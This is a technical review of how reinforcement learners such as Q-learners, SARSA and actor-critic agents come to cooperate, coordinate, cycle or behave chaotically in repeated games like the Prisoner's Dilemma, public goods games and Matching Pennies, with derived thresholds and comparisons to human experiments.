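Patience can support cooperation only up to a point when more agents share the consequences. Geng and colleagues study a public goods game in which each of k group members either cooperates by contributing c to a pool or defects by contributing nothing. The pool is multiplied by r_A in a productive state or r_B in a degraded one, then split equally among all members. In the productive state, the chance of degradation equals the fraction of members who defect. Recovery requires everyone to cooperate.

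If all members always cooperate, a defector in the productive state saves c but loses its own share of its contribution, r_A·c/k. It also raises the chance of degradation by 1/k, and a degraded round costs each member c(r_A − r_B). Cooperation is therefore better when

k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

In the degraded state, a single defector always blocks recovery, so cooperation is instead better when 1 − r_B/k < γ(r_A − r_B). This holds for groups of every size if γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1, which is the side condition Geng and colleagues attach to their group-size rule. If γ(r_A − r_B) is less than 1, the degraded state sets a second limit on k.

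With r_A = 2.8 and r_B = 1.2, the values in the simulations, the side condition is the stricter of the two inequalities for a group of three. It requires γ > 0.375, while the first inequality requires only γ > 0.125, and both must hold. For a group of four, the first is stricter and requires γ > 0.75. A group of five cannot sustain unconditional cooperation at any discount factor, because the limit on group size would be 4.4 even at γ = 1. In the simulations, which again used γ = 0.999, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew.

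In theory, permanent punishment works for much larger groups. If members cooperate only in the productive state, the limit on group size is r_A + γ(r_A−1)/(1−γ), which is 19 at γ = 0.9 and 181 at γ = 0.99. This assumes almost no exploration, because after a single accident has degraded the environment, the group recovers only if all its members cooperate by accident in the same round.

### Does patience always help?

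The thresholds suggest that cooperation becomes easier the more agents care about the future. Several recent simulations of Q-learners in larger populations are consistent with this. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026), agents on a lattice cooperated less as γ fell, and hardly at all at 0.7 or below, whatever the size of their neighbourhood. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) covers discount factors and learning rates from 0.1 to 0.9 and reports the most cooperation where γ is high and α is low.

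The two studies disagree about the learning rate. On the lattice, a higher α reduced cooperation in small neighbourhoods but increased it in large ones. The proposed reason is that agents with many neighbours face many different situations and see each one rarely, so they need to learn quickly from a few samples. The effect of γ looks more robust than that of α, though a cutoff like 0.7 is specific to one game and set-up.

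*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) argues that an agent with more neighbours has fewer successive encounters with partners who use the same strategy, which works much like a lower discount factor. Suppose, for example, that an agent meets one of n neighbours at random in each round and remembers each relationship separately. The effective discount factor from one meeting with a neighbour to the next is then γ/(γ + n(1−γ)). At γ = 0.9, it is 0.69 for four neighbours and 0.47 for ten. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, Grim Trigger would sustain cooperation with four neighbours but not with ten, although the agent is equally patient in both cases.

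Language models can take a discount factor into account without learning from rewards, so they allow a different kind of check. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested such agents in a donation game at γ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, with five runs per setting. Most models cooperated more at higher values of γ, and the pattern was clearest for reasoning models. This result supports the incentive argument but is only weak evidence about whether TD learners, which do learn from rewards, would discover the same behavior.

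One apparent exception is *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026), where reputation is part of the reward signal and cooperation was highest at an intermediate discount factor. At γ = 0.9 cooperators mostly kept cooperating, while at γ = 1 they switched to defection more often and defectors were more likely to keep defecting. The paper's explanation is that a very large γ overwhelms the influence of reputation. However, at γ = 1 future rewards never lose weight, so a steady positive reward has an infinite total and the estimates have nothing to converge to. A decline between 0.9 and 0.99 would be better evidence against the general rule.

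A more serious objection is that patience can favor defection. In every threshold above, defecting brings an immediate gain and a later loss, and γ multiplies the loss. If the loss comes first and the gain later, γ multiplies the gain instead, so a more patient learner has more reason to defect.

This seems to have happened in an early experiment with deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of independent Q-learners on two video games. In one of them, Gathering, two players collect apples, which are worth 1 each and grow back after a while. A player can also fire a beam, and a rival hit twice is removed from the game for a set time. Hitting a rival brings no reward, so its only benefit is the chance to collect apples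 undisturbed. The researchers counted frequent use of the beam as defection.

Agents with a higher discount factor learned to use the beam more. Leibo and colleagues think the likely reason is the delay between attacking a rival and benefiting from it. Suppose chasing off a rival takes the time an agent needs to collect one apple, but then brings an extra 0.2 apples in each of the next 25 steps. The later gain is worth 0.2 apples at γ = 0.5, about 1.7 at γ = 0.9 and about 4.4 at γ = 0.99, so it exceeds the lost apple only for the more patient agents. This explanation also fits the finding that even patient agents left each other alone when apples grew back too fast for one player to collect them all, since removing a rival would then gain nothing at any γ.

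Gathering's payoffs often make it a Prisoner's Dilemma. Leibo and colleagues matched aggressive and peaceful trained agents against each other, tabulated the results, and found that most of the settings that posed a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. So the payoff table does not determine whether patience helps. Memory may explain part of the difference. The agents chose each action from the current screen image alone, which shows where the rival is but not whether it attacked earlier. They therefore could not follow a policy like Grim Trigger, but they could still benefit from removing a rival.

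In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a single prey, and a capture earns a larger reward if both are nearby. Here too, agents with a higher discount factor defected more readily, by hunting alone. The delayed-gain explanation does not obviously apply, and Leibo and colleagues offer no other. Patient agents may have been further from mastering hunting together, because a higher γ slows value estimation and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. The experiment did not separate the effect of slower learning from the effect of valuing future rewards more.

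Deep learners can also fail to cooperate because of their network, not only their incentives. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a grid, where each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. All the agents used and trained one network, which took as input an agent's last action and those of its neighbours. Cooperation collapsed as exploration increased, most severely when the payoffs strongly favoured defection.

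Noise in the agents' choices does not fully explain this. Weng and Lee lowered the exploration temperature during training and measured cooperation afterwards, with learning switched off. They found that strong exploration had made the network distinguish less clearly between cooperative and defecting behavior and had narrowed the gap between the values of the two actions. Dividing the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, reduced the problem. The closed-form thresholds assume that an agent can hold a separate, accurate estimate for every situation, which may not be true when agents share a network.

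## Which outcome is reached when several are stable

Above a patience threshold, cooperation can last, but mutual defection is often stable too. What the agents learn therefore depends on where they start, how much they explore, and whether learning can take them from one policy to the other, as well as on their incentives.

### Taking turns in a two-state game

Barfuss and colleagues studied a Prisoner's Dilemma with two states. In both, a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Mutual cooperation pays each agent 3 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, while mutual defection pays 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The game switches states with probability 90% if the agents choose different actions and 10% if they choose the same one.

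The agents do best by taking turns. Agent 1 cooperates and agent 2 defects in state 1, and they swap roles in state 2. Each then averages 5 per round, more than under mutual cooperation. Barfuss and colleagues therefore describe the game as more a coordination problem than a cooperation problem.

An agent whose turn it is to cooperate in state 1 gives up the 2 it would get from mutual defection, but raises the chance of a switch from 10% to 90%. Being in the state where it collects 10 is worth 10/(1 + 0.8γ) more to it than being in the other state. If exploration is rare, turn-taking is therefore stable when

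0.8γ × 10/(1 + 0.8γ) > 2

which means γ > 0.3125. The corresponding condition in state 2 is weaker, because the agent gives up only 1 there. Mutual defection in both states is stable only when γ < 0.625. A more patient agent would rather give up 1 in state 2 to get back to state 1, where mutual defection pays more. Between 0.3125 and 0.625, both outcomes are stable.

Barfuss and colleagues compared learning rates at γ = 0.45, which lies inside this range. At both the low and the high learning rate, actor-critic learners took turns when they began at one of the two starting points and always defected when they began at the other.

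The researchers then varied the discount factor γ for all three TD algorithms. In one set of runs, each agent began by cooperating 51% of the time in the state where it would later give way and 49% of the time in the other. These agents always defected at low discount factors and moved toward taking turns when the discount factor was above a critical value. In the other set, both agents began by cooperating exactly 50% of the time in both states. These runs had no critical discount factor, and the agents never came close to taking turns.

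The even start does not lead to turn-taking because both agents have the same payoffs, parameters and policies. The deterministic equations therefore change both policies by the same amount at every step, so the agents stay identical, and turn-taking requires them to differ. Real learners would not stay identical, because their random experiences differ. Barfuss and colleagues also measured whether tiny differences between policies grow during learning. From the even start, they grew at exactly the discount factors where the uneven start led to turn-taking, so a small random difference would probably be enough to break the symmetry.

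An even start does not prevent agents from reaching the better outcome if that outcome is the same for both. In a different two-state game, where the problem was cooperation, SARSA learners that began at 50% learned to cooperate once γ was high enough. They did not cooperate when they played either state's game on its own.

### When exploration removes the defecting outcome

Geng and colleagues, in their work on exploration, study a game where defection is much harder to undo. Two actor-critic learners play a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. A single defection moves them to a degraded state where neither earns anything and actions have no effect. The environment recovers from this state with probability q = 0.05 each round.

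If both agents cooperate with probability x in the productive state, the long-run advantage of cooperating over defecting works out as

G = −c + γ(b − c)x² / (1 + γq − γx²)

Cooperating costs c and keeps the environment productive only if the partner cooperates too. If the partner always cooperates (x = 1), G is positive whenever γ is above about 0.20, so cooperation can last even among fairly short-sighted agents. But at γ = 0.9, G is positive only when x is above 0.48. Without exploration, two agents that both start with less than a 48% chance of cooperating learn to defect, even though their γ is far above the level needed for cooperation to last.

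Exploration changes this by pulling the log-odds of cooperating back toward zero. The agents settle where G equals the exploration weight η times the log-odds. The outcomes below come from solving this equation at γ = 0.9 for the four values of η at which Geng and colleagues map the basins of attraction.

| Exploration weight η | Stable rates of cooperation | Tipping point for equal starts |
|---|---|---|
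| 0.5 | 13% and almost 100% | 47% |
| 1.5 | almost 100% | none |
| 3 | 52% and almost 100% | 82% |
| 5.5 | 51% | none |

At η = 0.5, Geng and colleagues found that about half of all starting policies led to cooperation. At η = 1.5, all did except those that rule out an action entirely. Agents that explore this much cannot keep a strong preference for defection unless defection has a large advantage, and here its advantage never exceeds c. They cooperate often enough to keep the environment productive for longer, which makes cooperation more valuable. At higher values of η, exploration also weakens the preference for cooperation, and by η = 5.5 the agents cooperate and defect with nearly equal probability.

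However, exploration helps cooperation only when agents are patient. At x = 1/2, G is positive only if γ is above 5/6 (about 0.83). Below that, there is an equilibrium at every level of exploration in which the agents cooperate less than half the time. At γ = 0.5, more exploration only hurts cooperation, because the cooperative equilibrium disappears at an exploration weight of about 0.74 while the defecting one remains.

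### Risk dominance

At x = 1/2, cooperation has to pay against a partner who might as well be tossing a coin. Economists apply a similar test to the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They suppose that a player considers only Grim Trigger and Always Defect, and thinks the partner is equally likely to use either. The player's discounted totals are

| | Partner plays Grim Trigger | Partner always defects |
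|---|---|---|
| Player plays Grim Trigger | R/(1−γ) | S + γP/(1−γ) |
| Player always defects | T + γP/(1−γ) | P/(1−γ) |

Cooperation is risk-dominant if the top row has the higher sum. Multiplying both sums by 1−γ and cancelling γP leaves R + (1−γ)S > (1−γ)T + P, or

γ > 1 − (R − P)/(T − S)

With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, higher than the 0.5 required for cooperation to be sustainable. At γ = 0.6, the top row is 7.5 and 1.5 and the bottom row is 6.5 and 2.5, so each row adds up to 9.

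The difference comes from S, the payoff for cooperating alone. S affects how much a player risks by trying to cooperate, but not whether two Grim Trigger players can keep cooperating, because neither ever receives it. If S were −5 instead of 0, cooperation would still be sustainable at discount factors above 0.5 but risk-dominant only above 0.8.

A graded version of the test measures how confident a player must be that the partner plays Grim Trigger before cooperation is worth trying. The required probability falls from 100% at γ = 0.5 to 50% at 0.6, 20% at 0.75 and 6% at 0.9.

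### Q-learners and people in the same games

TD learners do not reason about what a partner might do, so risk dominance may not apply to them. Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites studied Q-learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in 1996 but did not vary the game, as Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) note in *Algorithmic Cooperation*.

Kasberger and colleagues vary the discount factor and compare Q-learners with people. They fix T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, and combine three rewards for mutual cooperation with four discount factors. For people, the discount factor is the probability that the game continues for another round. The researchers ran new laboratory experiments with 240 participants for four of the twelve combinations and used data from earlier studies for the other eight.

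The Q-learners remember one round and have a learning rate of 0.15. Their exploration fades during training, and cooperation is measured over 1,000 rounds after learning has stopped, with 1,000 pairs per combination. The last four columns of the table give the percentage of cooperative choices, first for Q-learners and then for people. The thresholds follow from the payoffs.

| R | Sustainable above | Risk-dominant above | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.75 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 |
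|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 19 | 9 / 36 | 38 / 52 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0 / 21 | 0.4 / 60 | 39 / 80 | 55 / 83 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 3 / 45 | 31 / 68 | 66 / 89 | 60 / 88 |

Risk dominance separates the games with low human cooperation from the rest. People cooperated at most 21% of the time in the three games where cooperation was not risk-dominant, and at least 36% of the time in the other nine. Sustainability separates the games less well because it groups R = 40 at γ = 0.5, where people cooperated 21% of the time, with the games where they cooperated almost 90% of the time.

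Risk dominance seems to be necessary but far from sufficient for these Q-learners to cooperate. They never cooperated in the three games where cooperation is not risk dominant, but they also almost never did so at R = 40 and γ = 0.75, where it is risk dominant by a wide margin. People cooperated 60% of the time in that game. One likely reason is that people have a lifetime of experience of cooperating, while the Q-learners start with none.

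At R = 48, the Q-learners cooperated less at γ = 0.95 than at 0.9. Many pairs had learned an odd policy that Kasberger and colleagues call Win-Shift Lose-Shift. It cooperates only after mutual defection, so two agents that use it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The share of agents with this policy rose from 56% to 64%, which pulled the average cooperation rate toward one half. People did not use this policy, and in the most favorable games they relied mainly on Tit-for-Tat, Grim Trigger and close variants.

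Increasing exploration fiftyfold made the effect of patience more abrupt. At R = 40, cooperation fell from 39% to about 20% at γ = 0.9, but rose from 55% to about 85% at γ = 0.95, slightly above the human rate. At R = 32, cooperation fell to about 8% even at γ = 0.95, and 92% of the agents learned to always defect.

Win-Stay Lose-Shift is not an equilibrium in that last game, although Kasberger and colleagues describe it as one. It fails the condition from the previous section, because (T − R)/(R − P) is 18/7 here and no discount factor can exceed that. Its absence is therefore unsurprising, and agents that explore a lot probably just discover more reliably that it is not an equilibrium.

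The learning rate had no consistent effect. Across the four games with R of at least 40 and γ of at least 0.9, the share of agents that always defected dropped from about 70% to about 20% when α rose from 0.05 to 0.1. But at R = 40 and γ = 0.9, raising α from 0.15 to 0.25 reduced cooperation from about 40% to 20%.

### A threshold that includes the learning parameters

Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, looks for a boundary that takes exploration and the learning rate into account. The starting point is a population of Grim Trigger and Always Defect players that changes according to a noisy version of the replicator equation. Its state behaves like a ball on a landscape with one valley at full cooperation, another at full defection and a ridge between them. At the risk-dominance threshold, the two valleys are equally deep. Schaefer proposes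 that Q-learners start to cooperate when

depth of cooperative valley / depth of defecting valley = K(α) × ε × γ/(1−γ)

ε is the exploration rate and K(α) is a correction that depends on the learning rate. Schaefer estimated K(α) by simulating Q-learners with one round of memory, running 100 games for each of 150,000 combinations of payoffs and parameters. K(α) rises from about 31 at α = 0.01 to about 1,400 at α = 0.1, so fast learners that explore a lot need a much deeper cooperative valley.

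With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the formula puts the boundary at about γ = 0.58 if α and ε are both 0.01, and at about 0.88 if both are 0.1. The risk-dominance threshold of 0.6 is close to the lower figure. Both figures are rough, because Schaefer estimated K(α) from games in which cooperation is much more rewarding than in this one. Closer to the sustainability threshold, cooperation increases gradually rather than abruptly, and some slow learners cooperate at values of γ well below the formula's boundary.

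The formula summarizes the simulations well, but nobody has derived it from the Q-learning rule. It also predicts only cooperation that recovers after mutual defection. Schaefer does not count Grim Trigger as cooperative, and found no similar regularity when including it.

Schaefer also compared the simulations with 24 sets of laboratory conditions and found correlations above 0.8 between how much Q-learners cooperate and how much people do. This is compatible with the large gaps in the table above. People cooperate more than Q-learners, but cooperation tends to be easy or hard for both in the same games.

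### How learners get out of mutual defection

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that two agents that always defect can learn Win-Stay Lose-Shift (which they call Pavlov), a change that none of these thresholds explains. The proof covers self-play, where both players use and update a single table of estimates. It assumes that the agents begin in mutual defection, that their table favors defection in every situation, and that γ is high enough for Win-Stay Lose-Shift to be stable.

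Which stable outcome the learners reach depends on their starting estimates. Q(DD, C) is the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection, and the other labels work the same way. The middle column shows the conditions for the donation game with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.5.

| Condition at the start | In the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Q(DD, C) > P/(1−γ) | Q(DD, C) above 0 | The agents give up constant defection |
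| Q(DD, C) < (P + γR)/(1−γ²) < Q(CC, C), and Q(DD, D) < Q(CC, C) | Q(DD, C) below 2.67, Q(CC, C) above 2.67 and above Q(DD, D) | They learn to continue cooperating |
| Q(CC, C) < R/(1−γ) | Q(CC, C) below 8 | They do not go back |

Suppose the agents start with estimates of 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting after mutual defection, and 4 and 5 after mutual cooperation. Without exploration, learning then has three phases:

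1. The agents defect and earn 0, so Q(DD, D) falls from 3 toward 0. Once it drops below 2, cooperating looks better after mutual defection, and both agents switch.
2. They now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation. This is Win-Shift Lose-Shift. Under this alternation, Q(CC, D) falls from 5 toward 2.67.
3. When Q(CC, D) drops below 4, the agents also cooperate after mutual cooperation. Q(CC, C) then rises from 4 toward 8, and they never switch again.

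Each phase takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/α, so without exploration a lower learning rate delays cooperation but does not prevent it.

Apart from its effect on incentives, the discount factor changes which starting estimates are optimistic. If mutual defection gives a reward of 1, the estimate for cooperating after it must start above 2 to be optimistic at γ = 0.5, but above 100 at γ = 0.99. The same starting table can therefore be optimistic for a myopic agent and pessimistic for a patient one. Optimism also seemed to matter in Schaefer's simulations, where Q-learners that began with pessimistic estimates cooperated less, although the boundary stayed in about the same place.

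When the agents explore, Bertrand and colleagues prove only that, if α and ε are small enough, the agents will with high probability leave constant defection and reach either Win-Stay Lose-Shift or Win-Shift Lose-Shift. Two agents that play Win-Shift Lose-Shift cooperate only half the time. In simulations at γ = 0.6, agents were more likely to cooperate at lower values of α and ε, and no run reached cooperation at ε = 0.2. Deep Q-learners trained first against a random opponent and then against themselves also ended up with Win-Stay Lose-Shift.

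Self-play is the main limitation, as Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge. Two players that share one table always change policy at the same time. If each has its own table, the first to try cooperating after mutual defection earns the sucker's payoff, which lowers its estimate for cooperating, and it may return to defection.

Kasberger and colleagues explain the frequent Win-Shift Lose-Shift among their separate learners in much the same way. Both agents have to start responding to mutual defection with cooperation at around the same time, and each then rewards the other for it. The agents often learned this strategy even though their starting estimates were far below the value of permanent defection, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but evidently not necessary. Early exploration can apparently replace optimistic starting estimates.

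Kasberger and colleagues also tried groups of ten learners that changed partners after every game, which should make such coincidences rarer. Cooperation stayed below 10% except at γ = 0.95 with R of 40 or 48. Win-Shift Lose-Shift disappeared, and the agents that did cooperate mostly used Grim Trigger.

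## Convergence, cycles and chaos in games of opposed interests

In the games so far, the learners could gain by cooperating. When one agent's gain is always the other's loss, no outcome is better for both, so the remaining question is whether the learners settle. They have good reason not to, because an opponent can exploit an agent that favours one action.

### Penalty kicks with changing roles

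Matching Pennies resembles a penalty kick. The kicker and the goalkeeper each choose left or right. The goalkeeper gets 1 if they choose the same side, the kicker gets 1 if they don't, and the loser gets 0.

Barfuss and colleagues use a version with two states. In state 1, agent 1 keeps goal and agent 2 kicks. If agent 1 jumps left, the game moves to state 2, where the roles are reversed. If agent 1 then kicks right, the game returns to state 1. Otherwise the state stays the same. Agent 1 therefore controls who keeps goal, while agent 2's choices affect only the current reward. If both agents choose each side half the time in both states, neither can gain by changing, and each averages a reward of 0.5 per round.

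The researchers ran their deterministic equations with an intensity of choice of β = 5, starting with agent 1 almost always jumping right in state 1 and agent 2 almost always kicking left.

| Discount factor γ | Learning rate α | Q-learning and SARSA | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | settle on even choice after about 600 updates | irregular |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | cycle around even choice | swings between extremes, then stops in a corner |
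| 0.9 | 0.02 | settle on even choice | irregular |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | settle on even choice, much faster | irregular |

Q-learning and SARSA fail to settle only when the agents have both a low discount factor and a high learning rate. They then cycle, but their average reward is still about 0.5. Barfuss and colleagues describe the actor-critic learners as apparently chaotic in all four cases, but one of the four runs settles, with agent 1 winning every round.

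### Measuring chaos

Researchers usually test for chaos with the largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, because a long cycle can produce an equally jagged curve. The exponent measures how fast two almost identical starting points move apart. On average, the tiny distance between them grows in proportion to exp(λt) after t updates. At λ = 0.05 it doubles about every 14 updates, so a difference of one in a million reaches one in ten after about 230. Small errors in measuring the agents' policies then make long-range prediction impossible, even though the equations contain no randomness.

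If the exponent λ is negative, paths from nearby starting points converge, though not necessarily on an equilibrium. The myopic, fast Q-learners, for example, have a clearly negative exponent but cycle through four points. They never settle, but anyone who knows the cycle can predict them. An exponent of zero usually means regular motion in which nearby paths neither converge nor separate exponentially.

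A positive exponent indicates chaos only if the agents' strategies keep changing. The actor-critic run that stopped has a positive exponent because the point where it stopped is unstable. Agent 2 loses every round there and would win by switching sides. Under the update rule, any small probability of switching would grow about 37-fold per update (exp(0.8 × 5 × 0.9)). Barfuss and colleagues explain that the agent cannot switch because the probability of its current action has reached exactly 1. In the exact equations that probability only approaches 1, so the run probably stopped because of the computer's rounding or the stopping criterion, which counts a run as converged when the change is less than a millionth.

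### Overshooting

The cycle at γ = 0.1 and α = 0.8 occurs because the updates are too large. The mechanism is easiest to see with a single variable, as in an example from *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017). Two drivers repeatedly choose between two identical roads, and each prefers the road the other avoids. They start with the same probability x of taking the first road and use the same learning rule, so their probabilities stay equal. Each update adds s(1 − 2x) to the log-odds of the first road, where s is the step size.

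Both drivers correct in the right direction. If x is above one half, the first road is the more crowded, and both become less likely to take it. But each corrects as if the other would stay put, so together they can go too far. Near x = 1/2, a small change in the log-odds changes x by a quarter as much, so each update multiplies the distance from even choice by

1 − s/2

The distance shrinks if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires s < 4. The table shows how x changes, starting at 60%.

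| Step size s | Factor | Start | After 1 update | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 53% | 51% | 51% |
| 3 | −0.5 | 60% | 45% | 52% | 49% | 51% |
| 5 | −1.5 | 60% | 36% | 70% | 24% | 81% |

At s = 3, the drivers overshoot, but by less each time. At s = 5, they overshoot by more each time until they alternate between about 14% and 86%. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that almost every shared starting point leads to this cycle at that step size.

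In Matching Pennies, the agents chase each other instead of making the same mistake together. The goalkeeper moves toward the side the kicker favours, and the kicker moves away from the side the goalkeeper favours, so their policies circle around even choice. Each update follows a straight line from the current point on the circle, which takes the policies slightly outward. Forgetting pulls them back in. For SARSA learners close to even choice, the update equations multiply the distance by

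√[(1−α)² + (αβ(1−γ)/2)²]

The first term comes from forgetting and the second from the chase. The value of future states drops out, because both states are worth the same at even choice and small changes in policy barely affect that value. The distance therefore shrinks when

α [1 + β²(1−γ)²/4] < 2

With β = 5, learning is stable only for learning rates below 0.33 at γ = 0.1 and below 0.78 at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.9, every learning rate up to 1 is stable. Barfuss and colleagues do not state this condition, but it fits their simulations well. For α = 0.8, it puts the boundary at γ = 0.51, and their learners converge once γ is slightly above 0.5. It also fits the slow run at γ = 0.1. At α = 0.02, the distance shrinks by 1.9% per update, so a hundred-thousandfold reduction takes about 600 updates. The formula is exact only for SARSA, because the maximum in the Q-learning target has a kink where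 two actions are equally good. However, the two algorithms' exponents were almost identical.

### Chaos from large steps, and from none

Large steps can also produce chaos. When Palaiopanos and colleagues made the second road 40% more costly per driver and raised the learning rate further, the equilibrium moved to x = 3/4 and the factor there became −3.5. They prove that this system has a cycle of length three. A theorem of Li and Yorke implies that it also has cycles of every other length and uncountably many starting points that never approach any cycle.

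This result depends on the exact form of the learning rule. The drivers multiply the probability of each road by (1 − ε)^C and rescale, where C is the road's cost and ε is the learning rate. Another rule uses 1 − εC instead, which is nearly the same when ε is small. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that this second rule converges in every congestion game at any learning rate that keeps 1 − εC positive. With two identical roads and the learning rate that gave s = 5, it brings the drivers almost exactly to equal probabilities in one update. A large step is therefore not harmful in itself, and a stability limit for one algorithm may not apply to a similar one.

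*Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) extends the first rule to large populations whose members learn at different speeds. If everyone learns slowly enough, the population converges. If everyone learns fast enough and the two options have different costs, it becomes chaotic. The average share of people using each option still converges to its equilibrium value, but the average cost per person is higher than at equilibrium, because each option's cost is highest when the most people are using it. By contrast, Barfuss and colleagues found that cycling barely reduces agents' rewards, but they found this in Matching Pennies, where the two rewards always add up to 1, so cycling cannot reduce the total.

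Other studies of chaos can seem to contradict these results, because they use α for something else. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, α is the fraction of past experience that a player forgets in each round, and new rewards enter at full weight:

Q(i) ← (1−α) Q(i) + reward of move i

A Q-learner multiplies the new reward by α as well. Rewriting one rule in terms of the other shows that the ratio α/β in this model is the Q-learner's temperature. In the continuous-time version, whether learning is stable depends only on that ratio and on how opposed the players' payoffs are, so the result concerns exploration rather than step size.

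The simulations used randomly generated games with 50 moves per player. Players with short memories converged when the game was close to zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Players with long memories often became chaotic, especially when their payoffs were less strictly opposed. In the most chaotic runs, a move's probability could fall as low as 10⁻⁷² before the move came back into heavy use. Such a move can recover only because the model updates the estimate of every move, including those nobody plays. A TD learner would in practice never try it again. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) reports that complex dynamics become more likely as players are added.

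With only two players and two moves, the type of game matters more. In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) find cycles or chaos in games like Matching Pennies, where the best replies go round in a circle, if players forget little and respond strongly to payoff differences. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, their model converges. It has no discount factor, however, and memoryless Q-learners that value the future can oscillate even in such games.

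Learning can be chaotic even when its steps are infinitely small. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) used the replicator equation to model such learning in rock-paper-scissors. In their zero-sum version, a tie gives one player a bonus at the other's expense. Without the bonus, all the simulated paths were regular. With a bonus of 0.25, three of the five starting points they tabulated led to chaos, with Lyapunov exponents up to 0.049. With a bonus of 0.5, four of the five did. On average the players still earned what they would at the Nash equilibrium, but their payoffs varied more from round to round.

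This happens because, without forgetting, the learning equations conserve a quantity, much as the equations of planetary motion conserve energy. The players therefore cannot spiral into the equilibrium or be drawn into a cycle from other starting points. Chaotic and regular paths lie so close together that knowing the starting point roughly is not enough to predict which kind will follow. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) shows that a family of learning rules has the same mathematical structure in networks of zero-sum games.

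### A conservation law for patient learners

In their work on exploration, Geng and colleagues prove a related law for actor-critic learners in any stochastic game, zero-sum or not. The law holds in continuous time and without exploration. They describe each agent's policy by its log-odds, so the two-state Matching Pennies game has four coordinates, one for each agent in each state.

Imagine a cloud of starting policies in this four-dimensional space. If the agents care only about the current reward (γ = 0), learning can stretch and bend the cloud but cannot change its volume. The advantage of one action over another then depends only on what the other agent does, so an agent that moves in some direction creates no force that pulls it back. With γ > 0 this is no longer quite true, because an agent's own policy affects the value of the states it will reach. The volume can change, but a weighted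 volume stays constant. The weight at each point is

w = det(I − γT)

where T is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the current policies, and I is the identity matrix. With two states, this works out as

w = (1−γ)[1 − γ + γ(p + q)]

where p and q are the probabilities of leaving each state. At γ = 0.9, w lies between 0.01 and 0.19, so the ordinary volume of a cloud can shrink by a factor of 19 at most.

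Without exploration, no equilibrium in which the agents keep using all their actions can attract all nearby policies. If one did, a cloud of policies around it would shrink toward a single point, which would violate the law. Agents can still converge on always taking the same action, because certainty corresponds to infinite log-odds and lies outside the space. This is why actor-critic learners could learn to cooperate or defect in the earlier games but cannot learn to choose evenly in Matching Pennies.

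Geng and colleagues find that the learners' policies instead follow a separate closed cycle in each state when γ = 0. At γ = 0.5, the policies in the two states influence each other and the paths become more intricate. At γ = 0.95, changing the initial probabilities by only 0.001 eventually leads to a completely different path. The largest Lyapunov exponent stays close to zero over much of the range of γ and becomes positive at high discount factors, which indicates chaos.

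An exploration weight of η = 0.1 is enough to reverse this. The exponent becomes negative at every discount factor examined, and at γ = 0.95 all ten randomly chosen starting policies lead to even choice. Exploration damps the motion by pulling each log-odds value toward zero at the rate η. Geng and colleagues prove that an equilibrium is stable exactly when η exceeds the fastest rate at which small deviations from it would grow without exploration. In Matching Pennies, small deviations from even choice circle without growing, whatever the discount factor, so any positive η makes the equilibrium stable.

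Sato and Crutchfield found that in some games, the play of learners with decaying memory can still cycle or become chaotic. Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023) report in *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game* that random mistakes can lead players to the Nash equilibrium in some versions of the game, but that play with mistakes can also cycle or become chaotic.

### Why patience steadies some learners and unsettles others

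A higher discount factor turns a cycle into convergence in Barfuss and colleagues' simulations, but it turns cycles into chaos in Geng and colleagues' simulations. Both use the same game, apart from the labels of the actions in one state. The following explanation is an inference from the two papers' equations, and neither paper gives it.

Because only Barfuss and colleagues scale rewards by 1−γ, rewriting their model in Geng and colleagues' units gives an exploration weight of 1/(β(1−γ)) and a step size of αβ(1−γ). With β = 5, these are:

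| | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent exploration weight | 0.22 | 2 |
| Equivalent step size at α = 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Equivalent step size at α = 0.8 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

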